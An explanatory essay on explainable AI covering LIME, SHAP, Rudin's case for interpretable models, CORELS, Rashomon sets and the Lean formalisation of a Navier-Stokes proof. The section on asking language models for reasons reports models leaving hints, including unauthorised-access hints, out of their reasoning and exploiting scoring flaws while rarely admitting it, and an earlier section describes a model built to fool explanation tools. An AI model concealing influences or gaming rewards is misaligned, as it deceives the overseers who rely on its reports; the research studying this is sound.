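These results describe the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues list this as a limitation and don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. A computer can quickly find reasons for a linear model's decision, but if the smallest reason contains 251 facts, few people will read it.

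### Giving up certainty for a shorter reason

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls length "one of the most visible limitations" of explanations with guarantees. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues had suggested getting around this by looking for facts that settle the decision with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They fix those facts, set all the others at random, and count how often the decision stays the same.

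For example, a committee of five decides yes or no by majority vote, and all five members vote yes. Any three of those votes are a sufficient reason for the result, since the other two can't change it. An explanation that names fewer than three votes gives only a probability of a yes result. The probabilities in the table treat each unnamed vote as a coin toss.

| Votes named | Ways the other votes could go | Ways that still give a yes | Probability of a yes |
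|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 16 | 11 | 68.75% |
| 0 | 32 | 16 | 50% |

With two votes named, the result changes only if the other three people all vote no, which happens in one of the eight cases. Leaving out the third name therefore lowers certainty by 12.5 percentage points, and leaving out the second lowers it by another 18.75.

These figures depend on the assumption about the unnamed voters. If each of them votes yes 90% of the time, naming two votes gives a probability of 99.9%. If each votes yes only 10% of the time, the probability is 27.1%. If the other three always vote together and are equally likely to vote yes or no, it is 50%. The explanation names the same two votes in every case, so its reader needs to know which assumption the percentage is based on.

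Sometimes giving up a tiny amount of certainty makes an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes/no features. A yes on the first feature is worth 1,000 points, a yes on any other is worth one, and an input needs 1,250 points to pass. For an input with a yes on every feature, an explanation that guarantees a pass has to name the first feature and at least 250 others. If the other 999 features are random, about half of them will be yeses, so an explanation that names only the first feature gives a probability of passing above 99.9999%. But an input with a yes on the first feature and nowhere else would get only 1,000 points and fail. If such inputs are common in practice, the one-feature explanation will often be wrong.

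Subercaseaux and colleagues also imagine a bank customer who wants a 95% reason for a refused loan, which they interpret to mean that 95% of applicants with the same profile would be refused too. But their definition gives the share refused among imaginary applicants who have that profile and whose other facts are decided by coin tosses. Real applicants' facts are correlated, as income and savings are, so the share of real applicants refused could be quite different.

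Shorter reasons are not necessarily easier to find. About 26,500 random tests are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many facts the model uses. But a program still has to choose which facts to name. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that for general yes/no systems, including neural networks, no fast method can reliably get anywhere near the smallest set unless P = NP, which would mean that many problems believed to be hard are easy. Later work extended this result to decision trees.

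Linear models are again the exception. Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast method for them that works if the customer will accept a probability close to 95%, say, between 94% and 96%. The method picks a random target in that range, so it is unlikely to pick a value where two probabilities are too close to tell apart. It then adds the most influential facts until the estimated probability reaches the target. They note that a bank that has promised at least 95% can aim slightly higher, because falling short could mislead customers and cause legal trouble.

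### Can regulators have all three?

Rao concludes from the mathematics that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error at the same time. Rao argues that people can understand explanations only up to some level of complexity, and that an unrestricted system can be more complex than that. Any explanation simple enough for them to understand must then be wrong somewhere, and Rao adds that the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity widens.

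That last step doesn't follow from the theorem it cites, because the lower bound is the same whether the gap is one page or a million. Suppose the bank with four rules has ten million customers and reverses its decision for 1,000 of them, chosen by lottery. An exact description has to list those 1,000 people, but the four rules alone are right about 99.99% of customers. If the numbers of customers and reversals both double, the list and the gap in complexity roughly double too, but the rules are still right about 99.99% of customers. Whether an error is negligible therefore has to be measured for each system, not inferred from the difference in length.

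Rao also assumes that more capable systems are more complex, which isn't always true. The program for a perfect chess player is short, while a table of a trillion coin tosses is extremely complex and can't do anything useful. The assumption is still reasonable for many real tasks, since a system that recognises thousands of diseases probably has to store a lot of information about them. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) treats the complexity of the environment and the performance of the AI as separate parts of the trade-off. Its result also covers every type of explanation, not just functions. However, it applies only to explanations that are completely faithful, so a regulator willing to accept a small error would need a different result.

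The third assumption is that people can understand something if its shortest program is short. Lage and colleagues' participants were faster when an explanation wrote out its concepts in full instead of using short names, so length in bits is a poor guide to what people can follow. Nobody has measured the limit that Rao's argument depends on.

A narrower version of the claim does hold, because for any particular system, some combinations of explanation length and accuracy are impossible, and a regulator who demands one of them can't get it. Rao suggests three responses: restricting complex systems, accepting a stated amount of error, or giving up on explanations that people can understand. Rao suspects that some existing rules already require impossible combinations, but a theorem about whole systems does not rule out a duty to give one person the reasons for one decision.

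Rao's recommendations partly allow for this by including different requirements for different purposes. A 17-year-old refused by the system with 50,000 rules needs to know only one fact. An auditor who wants to predict all of the system's decisions may have to read every rule or accept some mistakes.

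## How closely do post-hoc explanations match what the system did?

An explanation of one decision can be both short and exact, but most programs that produce explanations guarantee neither. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how far the explanations differ from what the system did. The designers of some early systems made the explanations differ deliberately.

### Why Wick and Thompson separated the two

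MYCIN answered a doctor's questions by showing the rules it had used. In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that such traces suit the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. An engineer looking for a faulty rule needs to see the steps the system actually took. A user wants to know why she should believe the conclusion, and a good answer may reorder the steps, leave out the dead ends and add knowledge that the system never used. They concluded that explanation is a separate problem, and that a separate program with its own knowledge should solve it.

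A program called REX explained the conclusions of an expert system that diagnosed faults in concrete dams. In one example, the diagnosis was that soil had eroded from under the dam. REX explained that the erosion had broken drainage pipes in the foundation, so water drained too slowly, pressure built up beneath the dam, and the dam slid downstream. The expert system may have reasoned in a different order from this explanation. Human experts give similar explanations when they solve a problem after several wrong turns and then describe only the direct route.

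REX's account could give an engineer good grounds for believing that the soil had eroded. It was much weaker evidence of how the expert system had reached its diagnosis, because REX might have produced the same convincing explanation if a faulty rule had led to the right diagnosis by luck. This may not matter for a dam, since an engineer can inspect the pipes. But a borrower who asks why a bank refused her has nothing comparable to inspect, and the only correct answer is an account of what the bank's system did.

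### How LIME fits a local approximation

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, explains one output of a model without looking inside it. Suppose the bank uses it to explain the learned model that labels applications "high-risk" from 300 facts. LIME works in five steps:

1. It creates several thousand imaginary applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's facts.
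2. It runs the bank's model on each of them and records the results.
3. It gives each imaginary applicant a weight, which is larger the more closely she resembles the real one.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few facts, such as six.
5. It presents the numbers in that formula as the explanation, for example "existing debts: +0.3, savings: −0.2".

For a text, LIME deletes words instead of changing facts, and for a picture it blanks out patches. It looks for the formula g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the model, π weights the altered inputs by their closeness to the original, L is the weighted error when g approximates f, and Ω is a penalty for using many facts.

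LIME can help people spot a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed some of its results to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning, and 10 of them trusted the program. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three did.

But the formula describes the model only near one applicant, and the range that counts as near has to be chosen. If the range is wide, the formula averages over applicants whom the model treats quite differently. If it is very narrow, nearly all the applicants within it may get the same label, which leaves LIME little to fit. A linear formula also gives each fact a fixed effect, so it cannot express that, under the bank's original rules, a guarantor made a difference only if repayments exceeded 40% of income.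 Because LIME creates its imaginary applicants at random, two runs on the same applicant can also give different numbers.

### How SHAP divides credit among the facts

SHAP is based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the facts of a case as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

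The bank's four rules are simple enough that we can do this by hand. The refused applicant earns €2,000, repays €500 on other debts and has no guarantor. Another customer, whom the bank would approve, earns €2,200, repays €450 and has a guarantor. Both want the same loan, repaid at €400 a month. We can change the second customer's facts into the first's, one at a time, and note which change turns approval into refusal.

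If the guarantor is removed first, repayments are only 38.6% of income, so the bank still approves. Whichever of the other two facts changes next pushes the share above 40% and gets the credit for the refusal. This happens in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, income or debts change before the guarantor is removed, so losing the guarantor triggers the refusal. The guarantor therefore gets four sixths of the credit, and income and debts get one sixth each.

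For n facts, the general formula gives fact i the credit

Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where S runs through every set of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in it, and v is the model's output once those facts have changed. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S change before i.

The result depends on the comparison customer, although the applicant and the bank's rules stay the same:

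| Comparison customer | Credit to income | Credit to debts | Credit to lack of guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,200 income, €450 debts, guarantor | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| €3,000 income, €200 debts, guarantor | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| €3,000 income, €200 debts, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| €3,000 income, €500 debts, no guarantor | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the applicant were compared only with the last customer, the reason in the bank's letter, "income too low", would seem to be the whole explanation. The arithmetic in every row is correct, but each row compares the applicant with a different customer who would not have been refused. In practice, SHAP usually averages over many comparison customers, so its scores depend on which customers the bank includes.

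Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley's way of dividing the credit meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the scores must add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. But calculating the scores exactly for 300 facts could mean considering 2^300 sets of facts, so SHAP usually estimates them. One version estimates them by fitting a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen to produce Shapley's division.

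Both programs can also run the model on applicants who could not exist, such as someone who earns €500 a month and repays €3,000. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. They built a model that decided real cases by race alone but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial case. The explanations often pointed to the fact used in the harmless rule instead of race. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

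### When the methods disagree

LIME and SHAP are two of many programs that score facts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had seen such programs give conflicting explanations of the same output. The team then compared six programs on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

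One measure of agreement is the share of the most important facts that two explanations have in common. If one program lists income, debts and age as the top three and another lists income, savings and job, they agree on one fact in three. Stricter measures also require the facts to be in the same order, or to push the output in the same direction. The programs often disagreed by these measures. The data scientists had no principled way to settle these disagreements and used rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite program.

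The four rows of credit above disagree and are all correct, so disagreement does not prove that any explanation is wrong. But an applicant who gets one list cannot tell that another program would have given a different one, and a bank that tried several programs could send her whichever list it preferred.

Agreement between explanations would not be enough either, because they can still leave out what a person needs to know. Suppose a model gives an applicant a risk score based only on her income. She earns €2,000 a month and scores 70, while the average over all customers is 50. SHAP must attribute the full difference of +20 to income, because income is the only input. The applicant wants to know whether earning €50 more would help. Two models could both give 70 at €2,000 and average 50, yet one could give 60 at €2,050 and the other 80. SHAP's explanation is +20 for both, so she can't tell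 from it whether earning more would help.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method whose scores are complete and linear, including SHAP. Scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline such as the average. They are linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Someone who uses such scores to infer how a model responds to small changes can do no better than random guessing.

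The theorem also requires a family of models flexible enough to behave very differently near one case without changing much elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this requirement. If the applicant knew the bank's model was linear, SHAP's scores would be informative, because a fact's effect would be the same everywhere. The theorem doesn't show that SHAP fails on every neural network, since a particular one may change smoothly. It also doesn't cover LIME, whose scores don't have to add up to the difference.

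Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. The bank could change the applicant's income to €2,050 and run the model again.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not be a complete record of how the model reached its answer. The hint test checks whether the text leaves out something that affected the answer.

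A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats the question with a hint that points to one of the options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint has very probably influenced it, and the researcher can check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They counted cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Some hints were harmless, but others would worry a supervisor, such as a message implying that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access.

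| Model | Reasoning mentioned the hint, all kinds | Worrying kinds only | Unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 20% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 29% | 19% |

The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space can't explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn high marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

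The percentages describe two models from early 2025 and don't necessarily apply to newer ones. They also depend on how easy a hint is to use. A model can follow "the professor favours C" without writing anything down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint in writing before it could use it, the written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. So the text is a better record of long calculations than of simple influences. A professor's opinion, an applicant's name or a user's evident wishes may be simple enough to affect an answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

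### Attribution graphs

Researchers can also look inside a language model, but its millions or billions of internal numbers mean little individually. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore train a second network to imitate parts of the original using "features", units that are more likely to correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme. They analyse this substitute by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing a particular output.

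In a small test model, the substitute produced the same next word as the original only about half the time. To explain a single output, the researchers correct the substitute by adding its difference from the original at each stage as an "error" term. They also copy the original's attention pattern, which determines which earlier words it draws on at each point. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original for that text, but the graph doesn't explain the error terms or why the model attended to those words.

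In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then output "Austin". This explanation could have been plausible but wrong, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, its answer changed to "Sacramento".

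In another of their examples, the model correctly added 36 and 59. According to the graph, one group of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct and anyone could check it, but it is different from the calculation in the graph.

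Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those graphs capture only part of what the model did. An attribution graph can provide good evidence about one answer, particularly after a test like the one with California, but nobody can count on getting a useful graph for any given answer.

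### A readable proof and its machine-checked code

For some of the mathematics that AI systems now produce, researchers have a complete, readable derivation to compare an explanation with, which they lack for loan models and language models. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the result is that a solution can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem.

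OpenAI published the proof both as a paper in ordinary mathematical language and as code for the proof checker Lean. The paper is 166 pages long and the code has more than 423,500 lines in 817 files, according to Villatoro's *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean* (2026). OpenAI described the code as a formalisation of the results in the paper.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the written proof with the code and finds different estimates and arguments. One mismatch is in a step that solves a simpler equation. Given a smooth function F, the step finds another function whose rate of change in a certain direction is F. The proof needs to limit how sharply this solution can vary. In the written version, limits on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are enough to limit those of the solution up to order m.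 (The first derivative is a function's rate of change, the second is the rate at which that changes, and so on.) The code requires limits on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5 for the same conclusion.

The difference arises from how the two versions add up an infinite series. Both break F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers, and k stands for the distance of a pair from (0, 0). The argument in the paper goes like this:

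1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/k^(m+4).
2. Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies each wave by up to about k^m.
3. Solving the equation can multiply it by about k once more.
4. The terms therefore shrink like 1/k³. The number of pairs at distance k grows roughly in proportion to k, so together they contribute about 1/k² at each distance, and the total is finite.

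The code instead uses a general lemma with terms that shrink like 1/k⁴. Its estimate is weaker because it needs one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion. Villatoro comments that such a difference may look irrelevant but can be crucial in mathematics. The code still proves the theorem, and F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order. But the check does not confirm the estimate printed in the paper.

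A second, larger mismatch is in the proof that two solutions must be identical. The paper limits the effect of pressure using the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The code's limit also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it rests on a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that the two limits are hard to compare, and that the code faithfully translates neither the paper's limit nor its argument.

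### How a wrong argument becomes a correct proof

Bastounis and colleagues use a school-level example to show how such mismatches can arise. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1) and neither factor is negative there. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1.

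A chatbot was asked to write a flawed argument as a Lean proof that would pass the checker. It corrected the argument instead of translating it, finding the right factors and returning a correct proof. Someone who knew only that the code had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

A common way of producing such code makes this more likely. An AI system reads a written argument, writes code, runs the checker and revises the code until it passes. The checker tests whether the code proves the theorem but does not test whether it follows the written argument. If that argument contains an error, a faithful translation cannot pass, so the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

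The same thing can happen to definitions. Bastounis and colleagues describe a textbook that defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution. For some equations there is no such n, so the definition is empty. But a standard Lean function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set has no members, so code that uses it still passes the checker. They prove that no program can detect every case of this kind, even with help that would let it tell whether any given program eventually stops. This result applies only to methods meant to work for every possible text, so people can still compare one particular paper with its code.

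Large mismatches have also occurred in practice. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 verified pieces of Lean code. Meta claimed in its paper that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined that book and concluded that the true figure was 0%. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

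### Is OpenAI's paper wrong?

In *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift*, Reed (2026) quotes Hansen, a member of the team that compared the two versions of the proof, as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong." Hansen added that they were not calling it correct either, and that both versions might well solve the problem. The code establishes the theorem, but mathematicians have to read the paper's own argument to settle whether it also proves the theorem. Circelli, another member of the team, objected, "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review."

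Villatoro read the paper twice and found its ideas convincing but its explanations incomplete in places. He is sure that it was written from the code, which would make it a post-hoc explanation in the strict sense, but he offers no direct evidence. Bastounis and colleagues treat the code as a translation of the paper. Either way, the argument in the 166-page paper differs in places from the one the checker verified.

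Bastounis and colleagues compared the two versions partly by hand and partly with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies in the step with the extra derivative, it reported the mismatch in under four minutes. They call checking both versions by hand "delicate and highly time consuming", and they examined only two mismatches in detail, so the total number is unknown.

*Unit* (2026), a paper about a proof checker, accepts the finding and proposes writing the informal proof in enough detail that each of its named ideas and steps has a counterpart in the code. This would make such comparisons easier, because readers could see, for instance, whether both versions use a lemma at the same point. The paper offers this as a way to organise the work, not as a test of faithfulness.

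*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that lists every assumption of a formal theorem beside the matching phrase in the written paper and marks any that the paper leaves unstated. An author can confirm the match without reading the formal proof, which helps when the code is long, as it was for one paper at 26,000 lines. The list could reveal that the code assumes five extra derivatives where the paper assumes four, but not that the paper and the code prove the same statement by different arguments.

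### The defence from idealisation

Scientists often explain things with descriptions they know to be false. Chemists, for example, treat gas molecules as points that take up no room. Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that post-hoc explanations deserve the same tolerance. On this view, LIME's linear formula can still explain the bank's model even though the two work quite differently, just as the chemists' description can explain how a gas behaves even though real molecules take up room.

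The comparison is good but limited, because scientists don't accept just any falsehood. In *Depth* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that a good idealisation misdescribes only things that make no difference to what is being explained. Air resistance barely affects a heavy ball dropped from a table, so leaving it out does no harm. But an explanation of why a feather falls slowly has to include air resistance, because that is what slows the feather.

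On that test, the models that followed a hint without mentioning it were not idealising, because the hint had changed their answers. The letter that gave "income too low" as its reason also omitted something that mattered, a guarantor who would have reversed the decision. Besold and Uckelman draw a similar line for people, who are good at inventing reasons for their decisions afterwards. They note that such rationalisations do not generally count as adequate explanations.

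REX's story about the dam is good enough for someone asking why the dam moved, but not for an engineer asking why the expert system reached its conclusion. The story leaves out the wrong turns in the system's search, which made no difference to the dam. LIME's formula is good enough if it predicts the model's output well for the changes an applicant is considering, which the bank can test by rerunning the model with those changes.

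Users of an idealisation also need to know where it stops working. Chemists know that treating molecules as points works well for thin gases and badly for gases that are about to turn liquid. The applicant who gets an explanation from LIME or SHAP doesn't know where it fails unless somebody has measured its errors and told her about them.

An explanation's average error rate may not be enough to judge it by, because the errors may fall mainly on one group. Subhash and colleagues use "homogeneity" to mean that explanations are equally accurate for different groups of people. Suppose a summary of the bank's system is right about 98% of applicants, but all its mistakes concern people with guarantors, who make up 4% of the total. The summary is then wrong about half of the applicants with guarantors. It would be a reasonable simplification for a newspaper article about the bank's lending, but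 a poor basis for advising someone who has a guarantor.

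## Can a simple model replace the complex one?

A bank that worries about misleading explanations could look for a replacement model that people can understand without them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that this is nearly always the right choice for decisions with serious consequences.

### Rudin's argument

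The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If an explanation always matched the black box, people could use the explanation to make the decisions and would not need the black box.
2. If the explanation sometimes differs from the black box, it will mislead people, who usually can't tell when it is wrong.
3. Simple models often predict as well as black boxes.
4. People should therefore use a simple model instead of explaining a black box.

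The first premise holds for explanations that predict every decision, but not for an explanation of one decision, such as "You are 17", which can be exact without replacing the model. Rudin describes something similar in an appendix. A bank's model might list hundreds of separate grounds for refusal over several pages, but the bank would need to show a refused customer only one ground that applied to her.

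To support the second premise, Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Even an explanation that always agrees might use different facts from the black box. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race itself, only facts correlated with it, such as age and criminal record.

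In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) think Rudin is too pessimistic about post-hoc methods. Some of these methods have passed tests of faithfulness that others failed, and an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault, as when LIME showed that a classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. This is a good argument for using such methods to find faults in a model, but it is less help to a defendant, who needs to know whether the explanation of her own score is correct.

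The third premise matters most in practice, because if a simple model made many more mistakes, a hospital might reasonably prefer a black box with an imperfect explanation.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested the third premise on records from Broward County, Florida. They used 6,907 people who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014, and tried to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. Their program, CORELS, produced this list:

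1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average across ten tests on people the program had not learned from. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would be charged again. The difference is much smaller than the variation between tests. Neither method was very accurate, since always predicting that a person would not be charged again would have been right 54% of the time.

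Finding this simple-looking list took an elaborate search. CORELS minimises the share of people the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.5 percentage points, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least that share of the predictions, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in each training set. CORELS chose from about 122 conditions, which can form nearly 1.8 million ordered lists of three and over 200 million of four.

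CORELS avoids checking them all by building lists one rule at a time. The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, so later rules can't undo an earlier rule's mistakes. If those mistakes and the penalties already exceed the total for the best complete list found so far, the program discards every list that begins the same way. It usually finds the best list within seconds and needs about ten minutes to prove that no other is better. The proof covers only lists made from those conditions, judged on the training data, so a different kind of model could still predict better.

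The comparison with COMPAS has weaknesses. COMPAS gives scores from one to ten, and reducing them to yes or no discards information. CORELS also learned from people in the same county, an advantage COMPAS may not have had. And according to Rudin, COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is too complicated to understand. The result is therefore good evidence that courts gain little from a secret questionnaire, but weaker evidence about complex learned models. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are a better comparison for those models. Angelino and colleagues found that CORELS also matched the forests' accuracy on these data.

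A short list leaves less room for data-entry mistakes, even when it is no more accurate than a complex model. COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of answers, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is about 73%, compared with about 3% for a form with three answers.

A readable model isn't necessarily fair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for black people than for white people. The rules at least suggest a possible reason, since black people in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white people. A defence lawyer could use the rules to challenge how heavily past offences count.

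### Loans, students and houses

In 2018 FICO, a US credit-scoring company, released data containing 23 facts about each of a set of loan applicants, for a competition to explain black-box models. The organisers had not expected anyone to find an accurate model that people could read. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several types of model on these data.

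| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting earlier ones) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

The additive model, which people can read, scored highest, but each figure varied by about two percentage points between tests, so the order means little. A single decision tree with seven endpoints reached about 72%, as did a points system that used 11 facts. The applicants were an unusually risky group, so the result might differ for a bank's ordinary customers.

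*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) found more mixed results on two public policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The school could tutor only a quarter of the students, and the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so Bell and colleagues also measured precision in the top quarter, the share of correct picks among the quarter of cases that the model ranked highest.

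| Problem | Model | Correct predictions | Precision in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Boosted trees | 89% | 77% |
| Students | Logistic regression | 88% | 77% |
| Students | Decision tree | 82% | 58% |
| Houses | Boosted trees | 89% | 85% |
| Houses | Logistic regression | 88% | 75% |
| Houses | Decision tree | 86% | 78% |

The best simple model's overall accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best complex model's for both problems. But the assessors care about the houses they will visit, where the complex model was seven points better than any simple one. If those rates held for the whole set, using the complex model would send about 380 more of the 5,400 inspections to houses above the price limit.

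The choice of simple model mattered too. On the student data, logistic regression did as well as the boosted trees, while the decision tree did much worse. But logistic regression can give a weight to each of the 33 facts about a student, which is more than most people can work through by hand. Bell and colleagues also found that teachers and property workers were no better at predicting the outputs of the simple models than those of the complex ones.

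These comparisons test simple models against older methods such as boosted trees. None includes a pretrained tabular model, a network trained on many other tables before it is used on the bank's data. Such a model might do better than both.

### The Rashomon set

Many different models did about equally well on the FICO data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that shows four views of the same murder. The Rashomon set contains every model f under consideration whose error rate L(f) is within a tolerance θ of the best model's, or L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ. If the best model misclassifies 27% of applicants and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 28%.

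*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses this idea to show how we can know that an accurate simple model exists before anyone has found one. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one that disagrees with it about at most 1% of applicants. Suppose also that the Rashomon set contains 50 complex models, any two of which disagree about more than 2% of applicants, and every model within 1% of any of those 50. Each of the 50 then has a simple model within 1% of it, which is also in the set. No simple model can be within 1% of two of them, so the set contains at least 50 simple models.

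The argument requires a simple model near every complex one. Rudin and colleagues consider this reasonable for tabular data, where shallow trees can often approximate deeper ones. The argument also requires a large Rashomon set, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a quick test for this. An analyst runs several very different methods on the data, and if they all score about the same, the set is probably large.

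### Why noisy data favour simple models

Data are noisy when the outcome depends partly on things nobody recorded. A reliable customer may lose her job after taking out a loan, and a risky one may inherit money. This noise makes good and mediocre models harder to tell apart.

Suppose model A is wrong about 10% of customers and model B about 20%. If chance then reverses the outcome for 30% of customers, regardless of who they are, A is wrong about 34% and B about 38%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to four. With a tolerance of five points, this moves B from outside the Rashomon set to inside it. In general, if chance reverses a share ρ of the outcomes, every gap shrinks to 1 − 2ρ times its former size.

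Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another effect, which comes from the way people build models:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of customers to another.
2. A model that fits its training data well is therefore more likely to do badly on new customers.
3. The analyst notices this when testing the model and switches to a simpler type, such as a shallower tree.
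4. Among the simpler models, a larger share are nearly as good as the best, which makes it easier to find one that is simpler still.

They prove the first step for several kinds of noise. For the second, they show that the gap between training error and true error is at most about σ√(2 log(N/δ)/n), plus a smaller term. σ measures how much the error varies, N is the number of good models, n is the number of records, and δ is the chance that the gap exceeds this limit. When they added noise to four real datasets, standard testing led to shallower trees, as the third step predicts. They checked the fourth step on 19 datasets.

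The formula also implies that we should expect less from a simple model when there are more records. The formula's main term halves when the number of records quadruples, so a bank with ten million past loans can safely fit much finer patterns than a bank with a thousand.

A large Rashomon set lets people choose between models. Rudin and colleagues describe a program that lists all the good small trees for a dataset. One such list for the Broward County records contains 1,365 trees. A court could look through them for a tree that ignores sex, or one in which an extra offence never lowers the predicted risk.

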